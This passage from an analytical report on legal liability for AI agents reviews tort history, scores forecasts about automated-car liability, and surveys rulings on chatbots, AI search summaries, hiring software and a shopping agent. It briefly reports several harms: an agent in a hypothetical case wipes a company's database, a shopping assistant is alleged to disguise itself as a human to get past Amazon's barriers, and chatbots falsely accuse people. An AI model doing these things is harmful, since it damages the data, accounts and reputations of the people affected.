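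Gary Schwartz tested this account by reading every tort opinion that the supreme courts of New Hampshire and California issued in the nineteenth century. He later added opinions from South Carolina, Maryland and Delaware up to 1860. According to Rabin, Schwartz found no real support for an earlier rule of strict liability, and found that judges applied negligence law firmly against industry and were reluctant to reject a claim just because the victim had also been careless. According to Open Casebook, Peter Karsten, another critic of Horwitz, also denied that negligence plaintiffs faced new obstacles.

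Gifford objects that Schwartz left out New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, the centres of the industrial economy. Rabin thinks Schwartz mostly read his cases correctly, but that the cases make the law look more generous to victims than it was. Whole groups of victims had no claim however careless the defendant was, including most people injured by a product they hadn't bought directly from its manufacturer.

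Injured workers were the main exception to Schwartz's findings. He speculated that judges pitied seamen and identified with railway passengers, but had neither feeling for railway workers. Rabin finds this strained and thinks judges saw a workplace accident as part of the bargain between worker and employer, a matter of contract more than tort. If Rabin is right, a forecaster should pay close attention to who has a contract with whom. Users of AI agents have usually accepted a supplier's terms, so courts may treat them less generously than injured people who never agreed to any.

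This dispute matters for Gifford's model because the railways are his clearest example of social utility outweighing everything else. If Schwartz is right, railways didn't cause a change from strict liability to negligence, because there was little strict liability to begin with. Gifford reports that John Fabian Witt instead attributes the rise of negligence to liberal political thought, under which the state needed a good reason to take a defendant's money. G. Edward White calls the link between tort law and a commercial economy of strangers "a bit of a chicken-and-egg issue" in Legal History Blog's *Ted White Q on Capitalism and Tort Law* (2012).

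Gifford replies that liberal thought was itself partly a product of the Industrial Revolution. He says much the same about liability insurance and specialist injury lawyers. He may be right, but if every rival cause is treated as an effect of technology, it is hard to imagine evidence that would count against the theory.

### The limits of a few episodes

Even if Gifford is right about all four episodes, they cover at most four of the sixteen combinations his four factors would allow if each could only be high or low. He also attributes each outcome to a different mix of factors. Because he doesn't fix their weights in advance, his model could have explained almost any result.

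Gifford also chose the episodes knowing that the law had changed. A fair test would include technologies that didn't change it, such as the autopilot, which courts handled with ordinary negligence law. His model covers personal injuries, so applying it to destroyed data goes beyond his evidence. Graham's themes are more modest, and he qualifies most of them with "may", so they are useful as warnings but too tentative to predict much.

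Both kinds of history rely heavily on published opinions. Rabin warns that studying famous cases creates a "foreground bias", which makes change look larger than it was. Opinions can also make change look smaller than it was, since the insurance adjusters Ross studied moved away from fault while the formal rule stayed the same. A forecaster who correctly predicts what appeal courts will say about AI agents may still be wrong about who usually gets paid.

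### Is AI different in kind?

Lior (2024) argues in *Holding AI Accountable* that tort law has handled every major technology since the Industrial Revolution and can handle AI too. Her best argument is that developers know an AI system may pursue goals they didn't intend, even if they can't predict the particular failure, and they sell such systems anyway. She would therefore ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, and she notes that the Restatement (Third) leaves this question to "judgment and common sense".

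Lior also suggests market share liability, which California's highest court adopted in 1980 for victims of the drug DES who couldn't identify which company had made the drug that harmed them. Each manufacturer paid in proportion to its sales. If the company in case B couldn't tell whose model had attacked it, a developer with 30 per cent of the market might pay 30 per cent of the loss. Courts have rarely applied the rule beyond DES, partly because it requires nearly identical products. Lior thinks AI models are similar enough, but a developer whose model almost never breaks into computers would reasonably object to paying for harm caused by its competitors' models.

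Lior thinks negligence is the wrong measure for now, because nobody agrees on what precautions to expect or how likely and serious the harms are. She still prefers respondeat superior, which would require a change in the law. She also describes a "natural cycle" in which courts start with strict liability and relax it as a technology becomes familiar. Liability for ground damage from aircraft followed that cycle, but courts required negligence from the start for New York's boilers and ordinary driving, and product liability became stricter as mass production became familiar.

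Balkin (2015) suggests in *The Path of Robotics Law* that courts may have more trouble with systems that learn, because such systems may do things nobody predicted or wanted ("Code is lawless"). Any new technology is likely to injure someone eventually, but the owner, the programmer and the hardware designer may each be unable to foresee how or when. Strict liability would solve that problem, though Balkin worries that it could stifle innovation.

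He doesn't claim that AI has a fixed nature that the law must accommodate. He points out that in 1991 people might have thought anonymity and freedom from borders were essential to the internet, but by 1999 it was clearer that governments could control much of its traffic. He adds that lawyers find physical harm by robots so striking partly because judges had already limited liability for purely financial losses caused by digital technology. On that view, the greatest obstacle in case B may be the economic loss rule, which predates AI and has nothing to do with how agents behave.

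Lior has more historical evidence, and Balkin identifies more precisely where the existing rules may fail. Their views are also less opposed than they seem, because a legal system can absorb a technology and still leave its victims uncompensated. New York's courts did not impose strict liability for steam boilers, so neighbours who couldn't prove negligence bore their own losses. A forecast that existing doctrine will survive AI agents is therefore very likely to be correct, but it doesn't help predict whether the company in case B will recover anything.

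## Forecasts about automated vehicles compared with what happened

Gifford built his model from legal changes that had already happened. Automated cars allow a harder test because several scholars published their expectations before anyone had been hurt or while the first lawsuits were starting. They made both predictions and recommendations, which need separate scores because a recommendation that nobody has followed yet isn't a failed prediction.

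### What the forecasters expected

In *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, Marchant and Lindor (2012) expected manufacturers to pay for a much larger share of crashes. They cited a federal study of 5,471 crashes. The driver was the main cause of 5,096, and a vehicle fault was the main cause of only 130, or about 24 in every 1,000. Suppose automation prevents 900 of every 1,000 crashes, and manufacturers are held responsible for 80 of the remaining 100. They would then face more than three times as many claims, despite far fewer crashes.

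Marchant and Lindor expected the argument that automated cars are safer overall to fail in court. A jury asks whether a slightly different design would have prevented this crash, and after the crash an expert can nearly always think of one. In the 1990s General Motors argued that its pickup trucks were at least as safe overall as most other vehicles, even if the position of the fuel tank made fires more likely in side impacts. One jury still awarded $101 million in punitive damages. Marchant and Lindor feared that such verdicts could keep a life-saving technology off the market.

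In *Machines Without Principals*, Vladeck (2014) thought ordinary product liability would work whenever someone could trace a crash to a human mistake in design, manufacture or instructions. He worried about crashes that nobody could explain. In his example, engineers have programmed a car to avoid hitting people, even if it must steer into a wall, but when a pedestrian runs out, the car brakes gently and hits her. She would struggle to prove that a better design existed, so Vladeck wanted courts to impose strict liability and divide the cost among the companies that built the car. He admitted there might never be such a case. Courts can often infer a defect from the accident itself. An Oklahoma jury did so when it awarded $3 million against Toyota over a car that accelerated suddenly for reasons nobody had isolated.

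Elish and Hwang found in a 2015 study of autopilots that courts had focused on the pilot. They expected no legal crisis over automated cars. They predicted that existing rules would cover the cars and that the person behind the wheel would still take much of the blame.

Gifford applied his four factors to automated cars in 2018 and predicted a system something like workers' compensation, in which manufacturers and road operators would fund a pool to pay victims, who would not have to prove who caused the crash. He expected far fewer accidents, great social benefits, and serious difficulty in proving fault when two automated cars collide. He relied on industry projections that such cars would be widely available to consumers by 2021.

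Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed a similar fund in a 2019 article. According to Ellen Bublick's review on the law site Jotwell, manufacturers would pay for every bodily injury arising from the operation of highly automated cars, whether or not the car was defective. The scheme would start once such cars made up 25 per cent of the fleet, and the present law would apply until then.

Calo (2019), in *Commuting to Mars*, replied that their plan assumed people would go on owning cars. He expected technology companies or cities to run fleets instead, which would give an injured person a different kind of defendant. He noted that in the 1990s the US Department of Transportation expected the intelligence to be in the road, with cars following virtual rails. The department funded a much-praised demonstration in California in 1997, but the cars that companies later developed rely on their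 own sensors, so a liability scheme written for smart roads would have been of little use.

### Test cars and robotaxis

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to be watching the road. Investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. They also found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone.

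Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The criminal case closely fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, but the company still paid the family.

*Nilsson v. General Motors*, filed in California in January 2018, raised the question that matters most for AI agents, which is whether a machine can be negligent. Oscar Nilsson was riding a motorcycle in San Francisco when he collided with a car operated in self-driving mode by Cruise, a GM subsidiary. He claimed that the car itself had driven negligently and that GM was responsible for it, rather than that the car was a defective product. GM denied that the car had been careless but accepted in its formal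 answer that the car had to use reasonable care. A ruling for Nilsson on that basis would have largely solved the missing-tortfeasor problem, but the parties settled within months and no judge decided the question.

Cruise also settled its most serious case, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about twenty feet while trying to pull over. Regulators and investors did more than tort law to end Cruise's service. California suspended the company's permits within weeks of the crash, partly because Cruise had not been open about the dragging, and GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

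Lawsuits against Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, have produced even less case law, partly because it has faced few serious claims. In 2024 Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re counted two bodily injury claims over about 25 million driverless miles, both still open at the time. A cyclist sued the company in San Francisco in 2025, alleging that a passenger had opened a Waymo's door into her path. No appeals court appears to have ruled in either company's cases on whether a driverless car's operator is liable to an injured stranger.

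### Benavides v. Tesla

The most important American verdict so far concerns a partly automated car that still needed a driver. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

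McGee was easy to blame. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was using Autopilot on a kind of road that the instructions told drivers to avoid, and he had pressed the accelerator to exceed the speed limit. In three months the car had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention, including once on that trip, but he could restore it each time by shifting into park and back into drive. Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. *Benavides* was the first such trial in which the victims were bystanders. The change in outcome fits Graham's observation that early adopters have weaker claims than other people, although two trials are too few to establish a pattern.

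Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation, as Fortune (2025) reported. She let the jury consider whether Tesla should have stopped Autopilot from working on unsuitable roads and done more to check that drivers were paying attention. The plaintiffs also argued that the car should have braked for obstacles outside its lane, and that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

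In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla owed only its own share of that, about $43 million, because Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports awards of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages that they share. McGee had already settled, and Tesla had reportedly turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

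Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the judgment from about $243 million to about $170 million.

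*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) makes the best case for reversing the whole verdict. Florida law judges a design by what was technically possible when the product was made, and the Chamber argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented this crash. It adds that each missing feature has a drawback. For example, a car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake unnecessarily and be hit from behind. These arguments are good on automatic braking but weaker on where Autopilot could be used, since Tesla had told drivers which roads were unsuitable.

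The appeal was still pending in early December 2026. There is about a 65 per cent chance that the appeals court will leave Tesla liable for at least some compensation, and about a 60 per cent chance that it will reduce or remove the punitive damages. EVMagz reports that a Florida state appeals court had already barred punitive damages in another Autopilot death case, brought by the estate of the driver, Jeremy Banner.

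Tesla has mostly avoided further verdicts. The Chinese news report *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a confidential settlement in September 2026 over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California, and another in June over a pedestrian's death. Cases that settle shortly before trial tend to be ones the defendant fears losing, so counting only verdicts could make manufacturers look safer than they are.

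### Britain legislated first

Parliament acted before there were any cases to learn from. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim. The victim doesn't have to prove that the car was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can reduce the payment if the victim was partly to blame, and can then try to recover the money from anyone else responsible, such as the manufacturer.

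When Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, ministers had not yet listed any car as covered by the 2018 Act. The 2024 Act sets up a system for authorising self-driving vehicles and makes a company responsible for how each one drives. It also protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the car drives itself. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so English courts have had almost nothing to interpret.

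Vladeck suggested in a footnote that if accidents became rare enough, it might be simplest to make the owner responsible through compulsory insurance. This came close to the British solution, although none of the American forecasts was about Britain.

### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast or proposal | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marchant and Lindor: design claims against manufacturers will matter most, and overall safety will be a poor defence | Right so far | The manufacturing claim in *Benavides* failed and the design claim won |
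| Marchant and Lindor: liability may keep automated cars off the market | Wrong so far | Waymo sells driverless rides, and regulators did more than lawsuits to stop Cruise |
| Vladeck: existing product law can deal with traceable faults | Right so far | *Benavides* used ordinary design and warning claims |
| Vladeck: courts should impose strict liability for inexplicable crashes | Untested | Data explained the best-known crashes |
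| Elish and Hwang: no legal crisis | Right | Courts and companies resolved claims under existing law |
| Gifford: a no-fault scheme | Untested | No American state has adopted one, but he set no deadline |
| Gifford: wide availability to consumers by 2021 | Wrong | In 2021 the public could ride without a driver only in a small part of Arizona |
| Abraham and Rabin: a manufacturers' fund | Untested | Automated cars are nowhere near 25 per cent of the fleet |
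| Calo: company fleets before private ownership | Right so far | Driverless cars reached the public as taxis |

The clearest errors concern how quickly the technology would spread. The United States has more than 280 million registered vehicles, so Abraham and Rabin's threshold of a quarter is over 70 million highly automated vehicles, while robotaxi fleets number in the thousands. Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year. Even if every new one were highly automated from now on, reaching the threshold would take more than four years.

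This delay also changed which legal questions came up. For years, a human was supposed to be supervising the cars that crashed, so juries and prosecutors could blame that person. Marchant and Lindor had said that responsibility for supervised cars would be divided between driver and manufacturer, but most other work was about cars that need no human supervision.

The forecasts also contained smaller errors about the law. Marchant and Lindor thought manufacturers could satisfy the duty to warn fairly easily, yet the *Benavides* jury faulted Tesla's warnings despite explicit instructions in the manual. Tesla's advertising had given the opposite impression. In a 2016 film, for example, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Marchant and Lindor also said that the consumer expectations test was losing favour, but Florida's highest court endorsed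 it in 2015, and it was one of the two tests that applied in *Benavides*.

Cautious forecasts that courts would apply familiar rules to automated vehicles did best, partly because they were easier to get right. A forecast of "no legal crisis" would have been correct under almost any verdict, even if the jury had cleared Tesla. Marchant and Lindor deserve more credit because they named the likely defendant, the type of defect and the defence that would fail.

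### Whether the lessons apply to software agents

Cars have institutions that most AI agents lack. A regulator can suspend a robotaxi company's permits within weeks, as happened to Cruise. Owners must normally carry insurance, so there is money to settle with. The victim usually knows whose car was involved and has a physical injury, so the economic loss rule doesn't apply. The company whose data an agent destroyed in case B may have none of these advantages. The forecast that manufacturers would pay for badly designed cars was right, but that is therefore only weak evidence that developers will pay for badly designed agents.

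Cars record so much data that the kind of inexplicable crash Vladeck described has hardly appeared, and AI agents can record every command they run. But in *Benavides*, Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, and an independent researcher then recovered it. Electrek reports that Bloom sanctioned the company for what she called willful violations. An AI company that keeps the only copy of an agent's logs on its own servers has even more control over the evidence, and an outsider would have no wrecked machine to examine.

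Defendants in AI agent cases will probably also settle when the harm is serious and they have a reputation to protect, so courts may not answer other questions like the one in Nilsson.

Driverless cars arrived later than forecasters expected because each one had to handle rare and dangerous situations and because people replace cars slowly. AI agents may not be delayed in the same way, since a company can give a new agent to millions of customers in a day. Forecasters who expect a similar delay could underestimate how soon courts will see claims over agents.

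### Case C: the delivery robot

The passer-by whose leg the robot broke is in a position much like Angulo's. She is a stranger with a physical injury, and she can point to a specific missing feature, such as a lower speed limit near pedestrians. The manufacturer's statistics showing that its robots injure fewer people than human couriers on bicycles would probably not defeat her claim.

If a remote supervisor was watching the robot and failed to stop it, a jury might divide the fault much as it did in *Benavides*, with 67 per cent to the supervisor and 33 per cent to the manufacturer. On a loss of $400,000, the supervisor would owe $268,000 and the manufacturer $132,000. McGee was a private driver, but the supervisor would be an employee of the company that runs the robot, which would have to pay the $268,000 under respondeat superior. Adding a human supervisor would therefore shift most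 of the liability from the manufacturer to that company.

If nobody was supervising the pavement robot, the injured person could plead, as Nilsson did against GM, that the robot itself moved carelessly. GM's concession that its car had to use reasonable care doesn't bind any other company, so a product liability claim is still safer. In Britain, the insurer would have to pay without proof of fault only if the robot were an authorised self-driving vehicle. Parliament designed that system for vehicles on roads, so a small pavement robot probably wouldn't qualify.

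Someone injured by a robot who can identify it and prove the injury has about an 85 per cent chance of receiving some payment without a court judgment. There is about a 3 per cent chance that any American state will set up a manufacturer-funded, no-fault scheme for injuries from automated vehicles by the end of 2030.

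## Court decisions on chatbots, hiring software and shopping agents

By early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on harm that an AI agent caused without being told to. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) called the question "wide open" in June. In August, a federal appeals court wrote that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what AI agents do (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

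Courts have ruled on related disputes about chatbots, search summaries, hiring software and a shopping assistant. Several defendants argued that someone or something else was responsible, such as the chatbot itself, the source websites, the employers who used the software, or the user.

### The airline's chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about flights. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. The answer linked to a page that correctly said the airline didn't give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that hears small claims of up to C$5,000.

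In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which is a careless false statement that another person reasonably relies on. He ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The case is famous for the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but this was Rivers's reading of Air Canada's submission. The airline said it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and he called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot simply part of the airline's website. Calling it a legal agent wouldn't have helped Air Canada, because a principal is normally liable for what its legal agents tell customers on its behalf.

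Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. But the airline gave him no information about how the chatbot worked, and he didn't say what testing would have been enough. In practice, the ruling came close to strict liability. It doesn't settle whether a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly would also have lost, and no court has to follow it.

Moffatt lost only money, but the economic loss rule didn't bar his claim because negligent misrepresentation is an established exception for people who rely on what they are told. The company whose data an agent destroyed in case B can't use that exception because it didn't rely on anything the agent or its deployer said.

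### Google's AI summaries in Germany

In a judgment dated 28 May, a first-instance regional court in Munich rejected Google's argument that its AI summaries only present what other people have published (LG München I, 2026). News reports such as *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) made the ruling widely known in June.

Two related publishing companies had sued. Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for one company's name together with the German word for "scam", and the AI summary for that search began with "yes". The summary said, among other things, that the company lured customers into subscriptions, and it connected the company with unrelated businesses. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning about someone else.

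Under German law, a court can order a person who interferes with someone else's rights (a *Störer*) to stop, even if that person was not at fault. A search engine that only links to unlawful pages is an indirect Störer and has to act only after learning of an obvious violation. The Munich judges treated Google as a direct Störer because its AI had generated its own text, which contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the algorithms, and it could have compared the summary with its sources.

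Google also argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI answers blindly and can check the links. The judges replied that a statement doesn't become lawful just because readers could find out it is false. They compared the users to people who read only a newspaper's front page.

The Munich judges also held Google responsible because the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue over the summary, since the websites had never made the accusations. This reasoning could matter for AI agents. The UKJT, by contrast, accepted that some victims of AI in England will have nobody to sue.

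However, the court only ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It awarded no damages, which require intent or negligence in an ordinary German tort claim.

A Berlin court reached nearly the opposite conclusion four days later. According to Grunecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court thought users understand AI summaries as digests of other people's websites, for which Google only provides the technical framework. The two rulings can both stand because the Berlin claims were about trade marks and unfair competition rather than false accusations, but the courts described the same product in incompatible ways.

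In the autumn, a regional court in Aachen also ruled against Google (Pfitzer, 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). Google's AI Mode, which answers searches in its own prose, had told users that a doctor had a criminal conviction and had been suspended from his job. Both claims were true of a different former professor. The doctor wrote to Google the day he found out, and Google replied that it would take no action. The court treated Google as a Störer, a party responsible for interfering with another's rights, and granted a preliminary injunction.

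Google told Xpert.Digital that it planned to appeal the Munich ruling (*When AI commits character assassination*, 2026). If it does, there is about a 65 per cent chance that the appeal court will still treat the summary as Google's own statement. Germany's Federal Court of Justice doesn't hear appeals about preliminary injunctions, so a nationwide answer will require a full lawsuit.

### Defamation suits in the United States

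Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI tools gave users false statements that he had been accused of rape, had a criminal record and had taken part in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. On 24 July, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court, a trial court, refused to dismiss his suit, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). The parties had not yet exchanged evidence.

Adams didn't decide whether a chatbot's output can be defamatory, because Google had conceded the point for the purposes of its motion. The main disputes were whether anyone else had seen the statements and whether Google had acted with "actual malice". A public figure such as Starbuck must show that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff has to prove this about the people responsible for the publication, so nobody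 has to work out what the chatbot "knew". The Singapore judges in the cryptocurrency case similarly asked what the programmer had known.

Starbuck says he complained publicly in 2023 and 2024 and sent two letters to Google's legal department in the summer of 2025. All 22 statements in his suit came after those letters. Adams thought the responsible employees might have read the complaints and done nothing.

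He also relies on the chatbot's alleged statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against people like him. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe these statements while claiming that the chatbot habitually made false ones. Adams left the question for later because nobody had yet produced evidence of what information the system could access about itself. The chatbot may well have made up the figure, as it allegedly made up the convictions, so this part of the case could fail quickly.

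The judge allowed the claim partly because Delaware courts require only that success be conceivable, an easier test than the federal one. Claims Journal (2026) said she "punted" on the new questions about AI.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia trial court had already ruled for a developer. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. After the parties had gathered evidence, the court found that OpenAI had warned the user about errors and that Walters had not shown that anyone at OpenAI could have known this output would probably be false. Google relied heavily on the case, but Adams distinguished it because she had no comparable evidence before her and because Starbuck alleged that he had warned Google.

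The companies had received complaints in Munich, Aachen and, allegedly, Delaware. Complaints help people whom a chatbot keeps defaming, but a company whose database an agent wipes in a few minutes cannot complain first. It would have to rely on what the developer or deployer knew from incidents involving other victims.

### Software that rejects job applicants

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used screening software from Workday. All of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday, which replied that the employers made the hiring decisions.

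In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in San Francisco let much of the case go ahead. American discrimination statutes define an "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin reasoned that Workday could be a legal agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had given it their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. A spreadsheet supplier wouldn't qualify, because an employer who sorts applicants with a spreadsheet still makes the decision. Lin added that treating software and human decision-makers differently could "gut" discrimination law.

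The legal agent here is the vendor, a company, and the software is only its tool. The ruling therefore does not support the theory that an AI agent is its deployer's employee. Courts normally use agency law to reach the principal behind an agent, but Lin used it to reach the agent, because the statutes expressly cover agents.

Mobley has another advantage over most victims of AI agents because he can bring a *disparate impact* claim, which challenges a practice that disproportionately screens out a protected group without good reason. He doesn't have to show that anyone meant to discriminate or was careless, so the missing-tortfeasor problem doesn't arise. Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination.

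In May 2025 she provisionally let him pursue his age claim on behalf of other applicants aged forty and over. Workday told the court that employers had used its software to reject about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, so the potential liability is very large. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

There is perhaps a one in four chance that, by the end of 2030, a federal appeals court will accept that a software vendor can be an employer's agent under these statutes. Even then, a court could easily limit the rule to discrimination law. In case B, the deployer took over a task that the user would otherwise have done, but no statute makes the deployer liable to strangers for doing it badly.

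### The design of a companion app

Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, its founders and Google.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. She held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, rather than from ideas or expressions in the conversations. An earlier court drew a similar distinction between an aeronautical chart and a mushroom encyclopedia. Conway also said she wasn't prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

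The claim against Google is especially relevant to AI agents that run on another company's model. Garcia alleged that Google had substantially helped to integrate its models into the app, so Conway let her argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. A developer that only sells access to a general-purpose model would have a better defence.

The companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's order. Other judges may find her reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

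Conway's distinction would probably favour the claimant in case B. Running commands that delete a database isn't much like an idea or an expression, and the lack of an approval step at the login page is a design feature. But her order doesn't address deleted data as a kind of harm, because Garcia sued over a death.

### Amazon and the shopping assistant

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the only one of these cases about software that browses websites and buys things, and the only one to have reached an appeals court. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose built-in Assistant can shop on Amazon for a user who has an account. Mondaq reports that Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity had disguised the Assistant as a human shopper to get around Amazon's barriers.

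Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. A company can sue under it if someone intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, obtains information and causes at least $5,000 of loss within a year. In March 2026 a trial judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued.

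On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), no earlier decision had settled the issue. Judge Milan Smith wrote for the court that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Only a person can access a computer under the statute, so he had to decide who was doing so, and he concluded that it was the user.

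This conclusion depends on how the software works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet runs on the user's computer, like any other browser. The Assistant sends pictures of the screen to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon's servers communicate only with the user's computer. Smith held that receiving pictures and sending instructions doesn't by itself amount to entering Amazon's system.

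He also worried that a broad reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for using an AI assistant, because the same statute creates crimes. Courts are supposed to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions "in other contexts, including tort claims". He added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its contracts with its customers. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, suggests in comments on it that a supplier might become the legally relevant actor if it does enough to help its users. He calls that line "undefined and currently invisible".

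On 10 September the appeals court rejected a further request from Amazon and left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court that relies more on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If Amazon can prove this, it may be able to reopen the question of access, because Smith limited his holding to the evidence before him.

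### Who answers for what

| Decision | Court | Stage | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | Canadian small-claims tribunal | Final decision | The deployer, for its chatbot's statement |
| Munich | LG München I | Preliminary injunction | Google, for its AI summary |
| Berlin | German regional court | Preliminary injunction refused | Not Google, in a trade mark and competition case |
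| Aachen | German regional court | Preliminary injunction | Google, for an AI Mode answer |
| *Walters* | Georgia trial court | Judgment without a trial | Nobody |
| *Starbuck* | Delaware Superior Court | Claim may proceed | Possibly Google, for statements after complaints |
| *Mobley* | Federal trial court | Claim may proceed | Possibly the vendor, for a function it took over |
| *Garcia* | Federal trial court | Claim allowed, then settled | Possibly the developer, for the app's design |
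| *Amazon* | Federal appeals court | Preliminary injunction lifted | The user, for access to a website |

The rulings mostly assign responsibility according to what each party did. A company that offers a chatbot to the public is responsible for what the chatbot says, a vendor that makes decisions for its customers may be responsible for those decisions, and a developer may be responsible for how it designed a product. The same company can have all three roles, as Google does when it both builds and runs a chatbot.

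This fits the older cases about machines. The insurer whose computer reinstated a policy couldn't blame the computer, and Air Canada couldn't blame its chatbot. *Garcia* resembles the product cases that followed *MacPherson*, since it concerns choices a manufacturer made before anyone was hurt. The Assistant ruling also fits, even though the company behind the software escaped, because the court looked for whoever was operating the software, as the court in the eBay case had. The user's own computer connected to Amazon's site, whereas Bidder's Edge had sent its program to eBay from its own machines.

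The disagreement between the Munich and Berlin courts resembles the one between the American courts that ruled on CompuServe and Prodigy in the 1990s. Legislation soon superseded the American rulings, so the German ones may also be a poor guide to the eventual rule.

Some evidence also supports Gifford's view that courts protect technologies they consider useful. According to MediaPost, Smith objected that blocking Perplexity would leave shoppers with fewer options and hold back a young technology for no good reason. American judges reasoned similarly about railways. But Smith was addressing whether to block a product before trial, and a judge who wants to keep a product on the market can still make its supplier pay for the damage it does.

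### How much these rulings prove

Of the nine decisions, only *Moffatt* and *Walters* resolved a claim for good. Three others let a claim proceed, and four concerned temporary orders. The total compensation awarded across the nine was C$812.02.

A refusal to dismiss is weak evidence about who will eventually win. Suppose a claim has a 20 per cent chance of success, and judges let 95 per cent of winning claims and 60 per cent of losing claims proceed. A judge's decision to let the claim proceed raises its chance of success only to about 28 per cent. The increase should be smaller in Delaware, where judges let claims proceed if they are merely conceivable.

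Settlements also skew the record of court decisions, as they do in the Tesla cases. A developer that expects to lose an appeal on whether its app is a product has a strong reason to settle with the family first, while one that expects to win has more reason to keep litigating, as OpenAI did against Walters.

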